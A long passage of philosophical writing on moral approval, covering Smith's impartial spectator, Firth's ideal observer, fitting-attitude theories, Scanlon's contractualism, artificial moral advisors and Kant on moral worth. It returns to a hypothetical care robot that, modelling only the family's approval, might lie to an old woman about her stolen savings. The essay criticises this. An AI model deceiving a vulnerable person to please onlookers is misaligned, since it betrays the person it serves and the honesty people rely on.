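Smith also said that sympathising is always pleasant, and Hume objected in a letter of July 1759. Erik Matson, in *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020), quotes Hume's complaint that if this were so, "An Hospital woud be a more entertaining Place than a Ball." Smith answered that sharing someone's grief is painful, but noticing that one's own feeling agrees with theirs is always agreeable, and that approval consists in this second feeling. A spectator at a funeral can therefore be sad and still approve of the widow's grief.

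Judging *merit*, or what someone deserves, involves a second act of sympathy. If a woman pulls a child out of a river, the spectator sympathizes with her motive and also with the gratitude of the people she has helped. When someone does harm, the spectator shares the victim's resentment. Smith put these reactions ahead of any calculation of benefits to society. He therefore held in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if he would gain much more than the rich man lost. An agent that only added up everyone's gains and losses might recommend the theft.

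### Judging oneself

According to Smith, people judge others before they judge themselves. Someone who grew up alone would no more know whether his conduct was proper than whether his face was handsome. Society gives him a mirror, because other people's expressions show him when they share his feelings and when his feelings disgust them. He learns that they judge him as freely as he judges them, and he begins to look at his own conduct as they would. In doing so he divides himself into two people, an agent and a spectator who tries to enter into the agent's motives as he would anyone else's.

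Smith's inner spectator is a kind of approval model. He wrote that when people judge themselves, they always refer to what the judgment of others is, to what it would be on a certain condition, or to what they imagine it ought to be. A man who has quarrelled with his brother could thus consult his neighbours' actual opinion, the opinion they would have if they had heard the whole quarrel, or the opinion they should have. Smith's wording leaves unclear which of these he meant, and his theory is quite different depending on the answer.

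Smith was clear that the spectator must not take sides. From where he wrote, a huge landscape of woods and mountains seemed no larger than his small window, and he could compare its size with the room's only by imagining himself about equally far from both. Smith thought people's own interests look too large in the same way. He wrote that a humane European who heard that an earthquake had swallowed up China would express sorrow and then sleep soundly, but would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet the same man would be horrified at the idea of letting a hundred million people die to save the finger.

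Smith explained this horror by saying that the man looks at the exchange as an *impartial spectator* would, and sees that he is just one person among many. Smith thought benevolence was too weak to explain it.

### Praise and praiseworthiness

Smith denied that people who see themselves through others' eyes must end up wanting only applause, although that could easily happen. He wrote that people want both to be loved and to be lovely, by which he meant deserving of love. They also want both praise and *praiseworthiness*, which is being the natural and proper object of praise whether or not anyone gives it.

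The two desires are easiest to tell apart when a person can satisfy only one of them. Smith said that someone who praises us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person". He thought a woman who wears make-up should get no pleasure from compliments on her complexion, because they remind her of what people would think of her real one. Smith knew that some people do enjoy praise they haven't earned, such as the liar who entertains others with stories of adventures he never had. He thought that the liar sees himself as his listeners see him and overlooks what he knows.

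In the opposite case, a man who behaves well and gets no credit can still be content, because he knows how people would regard him if they were better informed. A person can also feel guilty about a wrong that nobody else knows about. Smith mentioned murderers who confessed to crimes nobody could have traced to them, and concluded that the horror of deserving blame can be stronger than the fear of receiving it. That reading is reasonable, although a murderer might also confess because he is lonely or worn out.

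Smith argued that society needs people to desire both praise and being worthy of it. People who cared only about praise would try to *appear* fit for society by faking virtue and hiding their vices. The desire to deserve praise makes them want to actually be fit for society. The robot that models only the approval of Ana's family has nothing like this second desire, so it has no reason to prefer an honest answer to a lie that the family likes better.

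People who want to be praiseworthy can still use praise as evidence of whether they are. Smith thought that the less sure we are of our own judgment, the more other people's judgments matter to us. A poet can hardly ever be sure that his poem is good, and Racine was so hurt by the cool reception of his *Phèdre* that he resolved to stop writing for the stage. Mathematicians can prove their results, and the two greatest Smith knew, Robert Simson and Matthew Stewart, did not seem at all troubled when the public neglected some of their best work. Moral questions can leave people as unsure as poets. Smith described a man who has lost his temper in a just cause, fears that he went too far, and badly needs to hear what others think.

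Someone who uses approval as evidence in this way has a reason not to tamper with it, but someone who wants approval for its own sake does not. Smith gave the example of a man who bribes all his judges. The man may win his lawsuit, but he can't learn from the verdict whether he was in the right, and he would never have bribed the judges if that was all he wanted to know.

### Jean Calas

Smith called any actual onlooker the *man without*. He called conscience the *man within* and identified it with the imagined impartial and well-informed spectator. The man without has power over people because they desire praise and dread blame, and the man within because they desire to deserve praise and dread deserving blame. Smith compared them to a lower court and a court of appeal. If neighbours condemn someone for something he didn't do, the man within can overturn their verdict.

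The case of Jean Calas is a hard test of this. In 1762 a court in Toulouse convicted Calas, a Protestant merchant, of murdering his son. The executioner broke him on the wheel and burned him. Calas was innocent, and French judges cleared his name three years later. In Smith's telling, the disgrace seemed to trouble Calas more than the cruelty of the punishment. When a monk urged him to confess at the end, Calas asked whether the monk could really believe he was guilty.

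Smith thought that false blame torments innocent people, whereas a simpler theory would say that Calas should have been at peace, because he knew the facts, which the court did not, and his conscience must have acquitted him. Smith gave several reasons for the torment. Pain is sharper than the corresponding pleasure. A man can get rid of undeserved praise by disowning it, but if he denies a crime, people may not believe him. Hardly anyone knows perfectly what he is capable of, so when his friends distrust him, he begins to distrust himself. If everybody condemns him loudly, the man within delivers a favourable verdict only "with fear and hesitation". Smith wrote that the only effective comfort then is to appeal to a still higher court, that of an all-seeing God.

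The crowd's shouting shakes the man within, but Smith added that it perhaps does not absolutely change his judgment. Calas did not deserve blame, whatever Toulouse felt about him and however unsure he might have become, so the case leaves Smith's standard of right and wrong intact. The case is more worrying for his account of motivation. If an innocent man of unusual strength needs God's support against a hostile crowd, people who are weaker and less clearly in the right will often give in.

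### Gilbert Elliot's objection

Smith's theory did not yet contain all of this in 1759, when Sir Gilbert Elliot, a Scottish politician, sent him an objection. The letter is lost, but Raphael and Macfie infer from Smith's reply that Elliot asked how conscience could ever disagree with popular opinion, or be better than it, if conscience reflects the attitudes of society.

In his reply, which Matson quotes, Smith said he wanted to keep his doctrine that people's judgments of their own conduct always refer to "the sentiments of some other being", and also to show that a person conscious of his own virtue can hold out "under the disapprobation of all mankind". He enclosed draft changes, which went into the second edition. That edition was printed in September 1760 and dated 1761, according to *A Critical Bibliography of Adam Smith*.

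In the new passages Smith argued that real onlookers often lack information or have a distorted view, but that people can imagine an onlooker with neither fault. They can then appeal from public opinion to their own conscience. Smith still thought conscience had a social origin, writing in 1761 that it gets its jurisdiction largely from public opinion, "whose decisions it so often and so justly reverses".

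A person can learn to judge from others and later overrule them without contradiction. A girl who learns arithmetic from her teacher may one day catch him in a mistake, and what makes her right is the arithmetic, not his authority. In his sentence about conscience, Smith explains where it comes from and then seems to derive its authority from the same source, which makes it hard to see what entitles conscience to reverse public opinion "justly".

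Smith evidently became dissatisfied with the sentence, because he removed it from the sixth edition, published shortly before his death in 1790. He now wrote that the two courts rest on principles that are "different and distinct". Other changes also made conscience less dependent on other people's approval. An earlier version of the book began its discussion of conscience with the desire for other people's esteem, and added that nobody can fully satisfy this desire without deserving the esteem. In the 1790 version, the desire to deserve praise is largely independent of the desire to get it. Smith even suggested that much of the love of praise comes from the love of praiseworthiness, because people want the qualities they admire in others and welcome praise as a sign that they have them. He also cut a passage that described a moral being as accountable to someone else and required to regulate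 its actions by the other's "good liking".

The revision gives conscience its own basis for opposing the crowd, as Elliot's objection required. But the theory now relies heavily on an original desire to be worthy of approval, which it doesn't derive from approval itself. Some readers have thought the result inconsistent. The economist Jacob Viner suggested in 1927 that Smith, who was old and unwell when he made the revision, could no longer change his philosophy drastically but could still overlook its lack of unity. Matson, who reports Viner's remark, disagrees. He thinks Smith kept the social account of how people acquire morals and added advice on how to live well.

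### Prejudices that everyone shares

The people who condemned Calas were wrong about a fact, but Elliot's objection is more serious when a whole society knows the facts and approves anyway. In the town where nearly everybody thinks servants need beating, the townspeople can hear the servants cry. A townsman who keeps no servants has all the information and no obvious stake, yet he may still approve of the beatings.

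Smith discussed a case like this in the part of his book about custom. The ancient Greeks left unwanted babies to die, which he called murder, and he complained that custom had made the practice so familiar that even philosophers defended it. An Athenian father who consulted the man within would probably have heard no objection. Smith answered that custom can distort people's feelings about particular practices but not about conduct in general, since no society could survive if people's usual conduct were as bad as this. That may well be true, but a particular practice can still last for centuries and kill many babies.

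Recent scholars disagree about how far the spectator can rise above such customs. Fonna Forman-Barzilai, in *Adam Smith and the Circles of Sympathy* (2010), argues that the spectator can correct people's partiality towards themselves and their friends much better than he can correct the culture that formed them. On Raphael and Macfie's account, a man judges his own conduct by imagining what he would feel as an onlooker. This supports her view, because he has to rely on feelings that his upbringing has already shaped. Smith himself admitted, in a chapter he added in 1790, that people's readiness to admire the rich and despise the poor corrupts their moral sentiments. If so, an onlooker with nothing to gain can still sympathise too much with the master.

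On the other side, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that Smith's spectator lets people use judgments from outside their own society to examine local habits. Matson finds a range of spectators in the 1790 edition, from a neighbour who happens to watch a quarrel and has the usual local biases up to a godlike figure with superhuman knowledge and goodwill towards all humankind. People can form some idea of what this highest spectator would feel by thinking about people better than themselves, living or dead, real or imaginary, and his approval can sustain them when the crowd is against them.

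Both suggestions help, but neither guarantees an unprejudiced judgement. A foreign visitor may not share the town's prejudices but may have worse ones of his own. The highest spectator has no prejudices by definition, but people have to imagine his reactions, and a devout slave owner would have imagined that this spectator approved of him.

Smith's mechanism itself provides a better answer, because the spectator must also put himself in the servant's place. A townsman who seriously imagines being beaten for breaking a plate will find it hard not to feel resentment, and he would not have to imagine this to answer a survey of the town. If he thinks servants feel less pain than he does, he is making a factual mistake that a well-informed spectator would not make.

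But he may judge the servant's pain accurately and simply think that people of low birth deserve it. Then he is missing no facts and has no self-interest to set aside. The spectator he imagines will condemn the beating only if being impartial includes counting servants as equals. Smith's procedure can therefore expose prejudices that rest on ignorance or self-interest, as most probably do. It is much less reliable against contempt that has become part of how people feel.

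### What "praiseworthy" means

If being praiseworthy means deserving praise, it seems to involve a standard of what people deserve. Approval was supposed to supply that standard. If the theory has to assume the standard instead, approval does not explain what makes an act right.

Smith used "praiseworthy" in two ways. Sometimes he described a man who regards himself as others *would* regard him if they knew more. On this reading, "praiseworthy" means "what an informed and impartial spectator would praise", a definition with no obvious moral terms. Elsewhere he wrote that praiseworthiness expresses what other people's sentiments naturally *ought* to be, which sounds like a standard that even the spectator's approval must meet.

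A defender of Smith can try to reduce the second use to the first. To say that the people of Toulouse ought to have honoured Calas is to judge their feelings, and in Smith's theory people judge feelings by seeing whether they can share them. Toulouse's hatred is improper because a spectator who knows the facts cannot share it. The "ought" then expresses another reaction of the spectator. This isn't circular, because the spectator approves when he notices that his feelings match someone else's, and he can notice that without a prior opinion about what is right. This reading fits Smith's statement in the 1790 edition, quoted by Raphael and Macfie, that the precise measure of whether a feeling is proper lies only in "the sympathetic feelings of the impartial and well-informed spectator". Smith's claim is that the feelings of an imagined audience constitute propriety, and in the twentieth century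 the American philosopher Roderick Firth developed a similar idea into an explicit definition of rightness.

The defence leaves open why this spectator's judgment should be the one that counts. Smith would probably appeal to his window analogy, since everyone agrees that a person standing close to something misjudges its size. But people can check a mountain's size by walking over and measuring it, whereas they can check how much their own finger matters only by consulting the spectator whose authority is in question. When Smith says that the man within reminds us that we are no better than anyone else, he may be describing what an unbiased observer discovers, or he may equally have built a principle of equality into the observer.

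A member of a close-knit clan might well think that a good judge should favour his kin. He would choose a different spectator from Smith's, and the disapproval of Smith's spectator would give him no reason to change his mind. Hume could give him one by pointing out that if he judges everybody by their value to the clan, he will be unable to talk to outsiders about who is good and who is bad in terms they can accept. That is a disadvantage if he has to trade or make peace with his neighbours, though it will matter less if his clan is strong enough to ignore them.

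## Does it help to ask what an ideal observer would approve of?

A clan member who rejects Smith's spectator can ask why that imaginary judge should count rather than another. In "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952), the American philosopher Roderick Firth made the judge part of what moral words mean. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that any *ideal observer*, a hypothetical judge with full information and no partiality, would react to it in a certain way. The philosopher Richard Brandt took this reaction to be a feeling of approval. It doesn't matter that no such judge exists, because the definition concerns only how one would react, much as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it.

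Firth keeps the constitutive claim but replaces the approval of actual people with that of an ideal observer. Actual people's approval is then evidence at best, so the woman who campaigns against beating servants can be right before she has persuaded anyone. She and her opponents also genuinely disagree, because they make conflicting claims about the same observer rather than each speaking from their own feelings, as on Westermarck's theory. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this ground.

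Brandt also credited the theory with explaining why people facing a moral decision value advice from someone knowledgeable, impartial and consistent, and why they give up old opinions once they notice the self-interest behind them. Kawall (2006) quotes him at length in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*.

### Firth's six conditions

The Oxford philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list six conditions that Firth's observer has to meet.

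The observer is *omniscient* about non-ethical facts, so it would not make an error like that of the court that condemned Jean Calas. Firth excluded ethical facts because an observer who already knew what was right would make the definition circular. He included all other facts, even trivial ones, because he saw no way to pick out the relevant ones in advance. He argued that calling a fact irrelevant just means that the observer would react the same way without it.

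Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, describes an attempt, which Firth credited to Brandt, to avoid this problem. The test starts with an observer who believes nothing, adds true beliefs, and counts a fact as relevant if learning it changes his reaction. Firth objected that the result depends on what the observer already knows. If he knows that a man and a woman are unmarried, but not that they are engaged, he won't react to the broken promise when he learns that the man has married somebody else, so the test misses it. Campbell's solution is to go through the facts in every possible order and count a fact as relevant if removing it ever changes the reaction. Nobody could carry this out, but Campbell only needs it as a definition.

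The observer is also *omnipercipient*, meaning that he can picture all the facts vividly and at once. He would therefore not make the mistake of Smith's humane European, who knows about the earthquake in China but still sleeps soundly. Campbell doubts that imagination is what a good judge needs. A vindictive observer could use it to work out how to hurt people more. And a friend who loathes beetroot crisps still buys them for Campbell, because he cares about Campbell and knows that he likes them.

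A *disinterested* observer does not favour any person or thing merely for being that particular one. This rules out the bias of Ana's grandson, who got a car out of the theft of her savings. A *dispassionate* observer is free of emotions that distort judgment, such as a sister's jealousy. Giubilini and Savulescu take this to exclude all emotion, even compassion. But an observer with no emotions could hardly feel approval, so either the condition excludes only some emotions or the observer's approval is not a feeling. Firth deliberately left love and compassion off his list. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he argued that they help a judge only through the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, and he had already listed those.

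*Consistency* removes the influence of mood and accident. In the study of whipping and hair-pulling, people's answers often depended on which version of a story they read first. An ideal observer would give the same answer either way.

Finally, the observer is *normal* in all other respects, like an average human being. Without this condition, an observer could meet the other five and still feel nothing about torture, or enjoy it.

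### Two observers who disagree

Firth's definition depends on how *any* ideal observer would react, so it works only if they all react alike. Brandt doubted that they would. He studied the ethics of the Hopi of Arizona and reported that Hopi children played roughly with captive birds, which often died, and that adults saw little wrong in it. He looked for a difference in factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. If no such difference exists, a Hopi and a Quaker could both learn every fact, put aside every interest and still react differently to how the birds were treated.

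Taken literally, Firth's definition then implies that the children's play is neither right nor wrong, since ideal observers would neither all approve nor all disapprove of it. The philosopher Thomas Carson accepts this kind of result. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes him as saying that if ideal observers agree only about some questions, then only those have an objectively correct answer. That would be tolerable if ideal observers agreed about slavery and torture, but that is hard to show, since nobody can ask them.

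Brandt suggested revising the theory so that an act could be right relative to some ideal observers and wrong relative to others. He thought this would preserve most of its appeal. But it would also bring back part of the reformer's problem, because a townsman who is calm, informed and brought up to despise servants might qualify as an ideal observer.

David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989) defines values as exactly those things that we, rather than a godlike observer, would tend to value under ideal conditions. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. By valuing, Lewis means desiring to desire. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it desires the drug without valuing it.

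Values as Lewis defines them depend on our own dispositions, so it is easier to see why they would move us than why a stranger's approval would. But he admits that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to implying that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. It also shares Brandt's problem that people's responses may not converge. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls this nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories of this type. Lewis was also defining value in general, which includes things like a good holiday. As Michael Smith (1989) pointed out, a theory of rightness would still have to be derived from Lewis's theory.

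### Are "impartial" and "normal" already moral words?

If "impartial" means "fair", a definition of rightness that uses it is circular. Firth avoided this by describing the observer in psychological terms. A psychologist could in principle test whether somebody was disinterested without having any view about fairness. However, Firth still had to choose which psychological traits the observer has, and a clansman who valued loyalty to kin would have chosen differently.

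Ben-Moshe, who defends a more modest theory based on Smith's spectator, admits that the choice relies on a commitment to impartiality that people already have. He argues that even slaveholders have it, since they expect an impartial ruling when they quarrel with each other. They can then extend it to slaves by learning more about them and sympathising with them. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton wrote in 1788 that he had often slept in African towns in a house full of trade goods, with only a mat for a door, and had felt safer than he would have in London.

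Newton's change of heart shows that the extension can happen, although Ben-Moshe allows that Newton's conversion to Christianity may partly explain it. It does not show that a slaveholder who never makes the extension is inconsistent, because he can be perfectly impartial among the people he thinks count. Firth's definition is therefore not circular, but it gives the results his readers expect only after someone has made a moral decision about who counts.

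The condition that the observer be "normal" is more troublesome. If "normal" means "average", the observer has whatever feelings are common, possibly including contempt for people of low birth, which can persist even in someone fully informed. If it means "decent", it is a moral term. Campbell drops the condition and instead requires the observer to be benevolent, caring impartially about the welfare of all conscious creatures for its own sake. Because this observer cares about nothing else, Campbell ends up, roughly as one would expect, with a form of utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is how much welfare there is.

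### Knowing what the observer would feel

It is unclear how people, who are not omniscient, could know what an omniscient observer would approve of. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom Kawall quotes, argues that they cannot anticipate such a being's reactions. For example, people who disagree about the effects of a politician's policies would disagree in the same way about whether the observer would approve of her.

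Kawall replies that we can predict a reaction without sharing the point of view behind it, just as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. He adds that Firth was defining rightness, not telling people how to deliberate. People can use any method that works, such as talking to others who may notice biases they miss in themselves. Nobody has given a reason to think that an ideal observer's verdict on a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though it might.

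These replies work well for easy cases. Kawall says we can expect an ideal observer to react negatively to torture, just as we do. But a devout slave owner would also have expected the observer to share his feelings. A zoologist who predicts that the bat will turn left can watch to see whether it does, but we can't watch an ideal observer react. We can check only how well we know the facts and how free we are of bias, and this leaves open whether someone who knew everything would react as we do.

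### The observer's reasons

Suppose an ideal observer approves of telling Ana the truth about her savings. Presumably he approves because the money is hers and she has asked about it. But if these are good reasons for him to approve, they seem to be good reasons to tell her whether or not he approves. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the same problem about the gods' approval, though the ideal observer is better informed than those gods.

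Defenders of the theory can reply that the facts about Ana explain why the observer approves, and his approval explains why those facts count in favour of telling her. Arsenic's chemistry explains why it kills people, but it is poisonous only because there are creatures it would kill. Likewise, Ana's ownership of the money might matter morally only because of how an ideal observer responds to it.

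If approval makes acts right rather than measuring whether they are right, it is puzzling why informed approval should be better than ignorant approval, or why the observer has to be ideal at all. A doctor wants an accurate thermometer because the patient has a temperature to measure, but here approval has nothing to measure. One possible answer is that approval itself calls for information. An aunt who approves of Ana's uncle because she thinks he has been paying the bills will stop when she finds out what he did with the money, and will feel that her earlier approval was a mistake. This explains fairly well why the observer should be informed. It explains less well why the observer should be disinterested, because a grandson who likes his uncle for the car need not feel that he has made any mistake.

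The alternative is to treat the ideal observer as a perfect detector of what is right. His approval would then be the best possible evidence that an act is right, but it would not make the act right.

### What it is fitting to approve of

Many philosophers have thought that goodness depends on what people *should* approve of, not on what anyone does or would approve of. On the *fitting-attitude* account, something is good if it is a fitting object of a favourable attitude. *The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 2004) traces the idea back at least to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1889 that the good is what is worthy of love. A. C. Ewing defended a version in 1947. The account is plausible for many ordinary words. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* notes that one might reasonably say an admirable person is, by definition,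 someone it is fitting to admire.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon put the idea in terms of reasons. On his *buck-passing account*, to be valuable is to have other properties that give people reasons to respond favourably. If a nurse is patient and honest, those qualities are the reasons to admire her, and her goodness is not a further reason.

If a demon threatened to torture everyone who did not admire him, people would have an excellent reason to admire him, but he would not be admirable. If being good meant being something people have reason to admire, he would be good. This is the *wrong kind of reason* problem. The threat is a reason to admire the demon, but it has no bearing on whether he deserves admiration. In the philosopher Roger Crisp's version, which gave Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen their title, the demon demands that his victim prefer a saucer of mud.

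Reasons of the wrong kind can also count against an attitude. A rich and generous friend may stop giving you presents if he suspects you envy him. That is a reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions any less enviable.

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished between reasons that come from the object of an attitude and reasons that come from the attitude itself. The nurse's honesty is a fact about the nurse, whereas escaping torture is a benefit of admiring the demon. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen do not think this distinction solves the problem, because the demon's practice of torturing those who don't admire him is also a fact about the demon. The bad reason can therefore be redescribed as one that comes from the object.

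Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer another idea, that a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and be what the person admires the object *for*. People admire the nurse for her honesty, but even someone who managed to admire the demon would hardly do so for his threats. This handles most cases, but they find special ones where it seems to fail, and they are not sure that the problem can be solved. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, avoid the problem by treating fittingness as basic and not defining it in terms of reasons. On their view, it is not fitting to admire the demon. This is true, but then approval doesn't explain goodness until we already understand what it means for approval to be fitting.

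The demon is less of a problem for Firth's theory, because the theory depends on what the observer *would* feel, not on what he has reason to feel. Campbell prefers theories of this type partly because they do not need to add fittingness. The problem is greater for anyone who relies on the approval of actual people. An employer who fires everyone who criticises him may get excellent ratings, some of which may be sincere.

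### Scanlon's test

Scanlon also proposed a test for right and wrong, which does not depend on approval at all. According to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it would be one that somebody could reasonably reject. Scanlon has in mind people who are looking for principles that others with the same aim could accept too. Roughly, the test works like this:

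1. State a principle that would permit the act.
2. Ask what the principle would cost the people it affects, taking each position separately.
3. Ask what it would cost people if the principle were forbidden instead.
4. If somebody's objection to permitting the act is stronger than anybody's objection to forbidding it, that person can reasonably reject the principle.

People often accept what they could reasonably reject. The poor man among the Rejangs, who valued his own life less than a rich man's, might have approved of a rule that gave him less protection, but the rule would still have failed the test. People also reject what they have no good reason to reject, as a thief does when he objects to returning the money.

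Scanlon also doesn't add up objections from different people. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as Jones's. Counting approvals could easily favour continuing the broadcast, because the viewers outnumber Jones.

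If "reasonably" rejecting a principle requires a morally sound objection, the test is circular. Scanlon answers that people can compare burdens, such as electric shocks and a missed goal, without first deciding what is right. Critics also ask whether the shocks alone make it wrong to leave Jones there, in which case his ability to reject the principle adds nothing. Scanlon thought this ability explains why we should care about wrongness at all, because we want to be able to justify ourselves to other people.

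### Ana's savings again

When Ana asks in front of her family whether her money is still in the bank, the robot can tell her that it is gone, change the subject or lie.

Firth's observer knows who took the money and whether anyone could get it back. He can imagine Ana's shock as vividly as the family's embarrassment, and he has nothing of his own at stake. If telling Ana the truth could save what is left of the money, it is hard to believe he would approve of the lie.

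But suppose that the money is gone for good and that Ana will forget the answer by evening. If she asks every morning, an honest robot will give her the same terrible news each time. Campbell's benevolent observer, who cares only about welfare, might well approve of the lie. Another observer, equally well informed, might feel that nobody should lie to an old woman this way, whether or not she remembers it. Both seem to meet Firth's conditions, so this may be the kind of disagreement that Brandt expected.

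Scanlon's test requires a principle, which here could be that carers may lie to forgetful people about their money to protect the relatives who took it. Ana could reasonably reject this principle because it would leave her defenceless against the people closest to her. The relatives could object that honesty would expose them, but that objection is much weaker. The number of relatives in the room makes no difference to this test, whereas in the earlier averages, adding two relatives was enough to make the robot lie.

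A different principle might allow a carer to put off a painful answer for an hour to give it in private. Ana would have little reason to reject that principle, so the robot may talk about lunch for now, provided it tells her later. The case of the daily bad news remains difficult because Ana has strong objections both to being deceived and to being grief-stricken every morning, and the test gives no way to weigh one against the other. It does at least focus on Ana's own interests and exclude the family's opinion of the robot.

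### Building an ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu have proposed building something like an ideal observer, an *artificial moral advisor*. This program would collect information, apply moral criteria that its user supplies and recommend what to do. It might tell someone who cares about the environment which bin to put a cup in, or find a restaurant that serves no factory-farmed meat. If the user could not state any principles, the program would ask about particular cases and work out rules from the answers. It could also rank the options by how well they fit those rules.

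The advisor would be consistent, dispassionate, and far better informed than its user. It would differ from Firth's observer because its advice would take the form "if *these* are your principles, then you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu chose this design because it respects users' autonomy, though they think ethical relativism is indefensible. They also hope the advice will sometimes make people reconsider. A user who claims to be a strict utilitarian might be told to give away half her income, and then have to decide whether to do so or change her principles.

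An advisor like this could serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore want to add "moral filters", chosen with the help of moral experts, which would for example stop the program from advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that the program would then be unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified. A filter against theft would not help in Ana's house, because the theft has already happened. If her uncle told his advisor that he valued peace in the family most, it might well recommend the lie, unless the experts had included a filter against deception. The quality of the advice in such a case depends on the moral judgment of the people who chose the filters, who are not ideal observers.

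Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, considers using AI to supplement the spectator that Smith thought people carry within them. He starts from three criticisms of Smith: the inner spectator shares its society's biases, there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and nobody can tell in advance whether its verdicts are justified. A model trained on a wider range of societies than any one person could know might reduce the bias. If it could also explain its answers, people could question it more methodically than they question their own consciences.

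Tomczak is cautious about both suggestions. A model that has learned only from our society could reinforce our faults. The third criticism would also remain, because if the machine's output conflicted with a person's conscience, there might be no way to tell which was better justified. He wants people to keep responsibility for their decisions and to use the machine mainly when they already doubt their own judgment.

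Training data from more societies would still come only from actual people. Nobody has recorded the reactions of an omniscient and disinterested observer, so engineers can neither train a machine on them nor check its predictions against them. Engineers can correct for particular faults, for example by giving raters more facts or excluding those with a stake in the outcome, but each correction brings the machine closer to an ideal that somebody had to choose.

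## Is an action less moral if it is done to be approved of?

Suppose that it is right to tell Ana the truth about her savings, whatever makes it right. Three human carers might each tell her for a different reason. Nora knows that the social worker is listening, and she wants to be admired. Paul isn't sure whether Ana should know, but he sees that the social worker would approve and, because he trusts her judgment, takes this as a sign that telling Ana is right. Edith wants to be a carer who deserves approval, whether or not she gets any. All three tell Ana the same thing, but they may not deserve the same credit for it.

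### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, a young man called Glaucon tells Socrates about Gyges, a shepherd who served the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens a chasm, and Gyges climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He discovers he becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting towards his palm. He soon seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He says both men would take whatever they liked from the market, because nobody could resist.

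Glaucon doesn't believe this view himself and wants Socrates to refute it. On this view, people would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they most fear being wronged and unable to retaliate. They therefore agree not to wrong one another, and keep the agreement only because they are too weak to break it. If a man had the ring and never misused it, the others would privately think him an idiot. They would still praise him in front of one another for fear of being robbed themselves, so their praise would be a sanction that didn't reflect approval.

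Glaucon's story is about what moves people to act justly. It can't show that everyone would steal if no one could see them, because Glaucon made up the ending. Experiments comparing observed and unobserved conduct are a better guide. Even if he were right about everyone, it would still be just to pay for one's vegetables, though we would have less reason to admire people for paying.

The ring hides a person from others but doesn't stop him from imagining their admiration, so Glaucon adds a harder test. He describes a perfectly unjust man whom everyone thinks just, and a perfectly just man whom everyone thinks wicked, and who is whipped, racked and finally impaled. Jean Calas came close to being this just man. Glaucon says of the just man that "there must be no seeming," because otherwise nobody could tell whether he cared about justice or about the honours it brings. Glaucon's brother Adeimantus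 complains that parents urge their sons to be just for the sake of reputation, from which a clever boy will conclude that he needs only the reputation.

If the social worker goes home early, Nora loses her reason to tell Ana anything. Paul loses his adviser but still wants to do the right thing, though he may now get it wrong. Edith carries on as before. This separates Nora from the other two, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with her motive.

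### Praise but not esteem

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant held that an act has moral worth only if the agent does it *from duty*, that is, because duty requires it. The shopkeeper's fair pricing agrees with duty but has no moral worth, because he does it for his own benefit.

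Kant was equally strict about people who enjoy making others happy, and he compared their kindness to the love of honour. When the love of honour fortunately leads someone to do what is useful and right, he wrote, it "deserves praise and encouragement, but not esteem". This depends on fortune because people who want honour will do whatever their neighbours honour, whether or not it is right. Nora would both feed the poor and drive out strangers in the town that applauds the two equally.

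Kant would praise Nora, which is exactly what she wanted. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly explains in *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* that Kant saw praise as a useful response to a motive that tends to produce right acts. Kant also thought people should develop such motives in themselves, including compassion and a sense of honour, in case their sense of duty fails them. The social worker would therefore do well to compliment Nora even if she can tell that Nora acted to win approval.

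It is harder to accept that affection deserves no more esteem than vanity. A carer who tells Ana the truth out of fondness for her seems better than Nora, but neither carer's action has moral worth under Kant's test.

None of this makes it less right to tell Ana. In Arpaly's earlier paper, also called *Moral Worth* (2002), two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. The donations are equally desirable, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise. Utilitarians can accept this as easily as Kantians can, and Arpaly quotes John Stuart Mill, who accepted it. A wish for approval may also make someone do the wrong thing, but then the objection is to what she did as well as to her motive.

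### What earns the credit

Arpaly argues that people deserve moral credit when they act for the reasons that make their act right. The shopkeeper doesn't, so it is an accident that he does the right thing. His fair prices would still be accidental even if honesty were always profitable and the profit motive therefore reliable, just as it is an accident if somebody who reads *Lolita* for the scandal ends up reading a great novel.

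On Arpaly's view, then, people who act only for approval deserve no moral credit, even if their audience approves of the right things. In the imaginary town where people approve only of what really helps their neighbours, Nora would behave impeccably all her life, but only because she wanted their approval.

Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, defends a similar view, on which the reasons that move the agent must be the same as the reasons that justify the act. Markovits thinks this condition counts against utilitarianism, because combining the two has implausible results.

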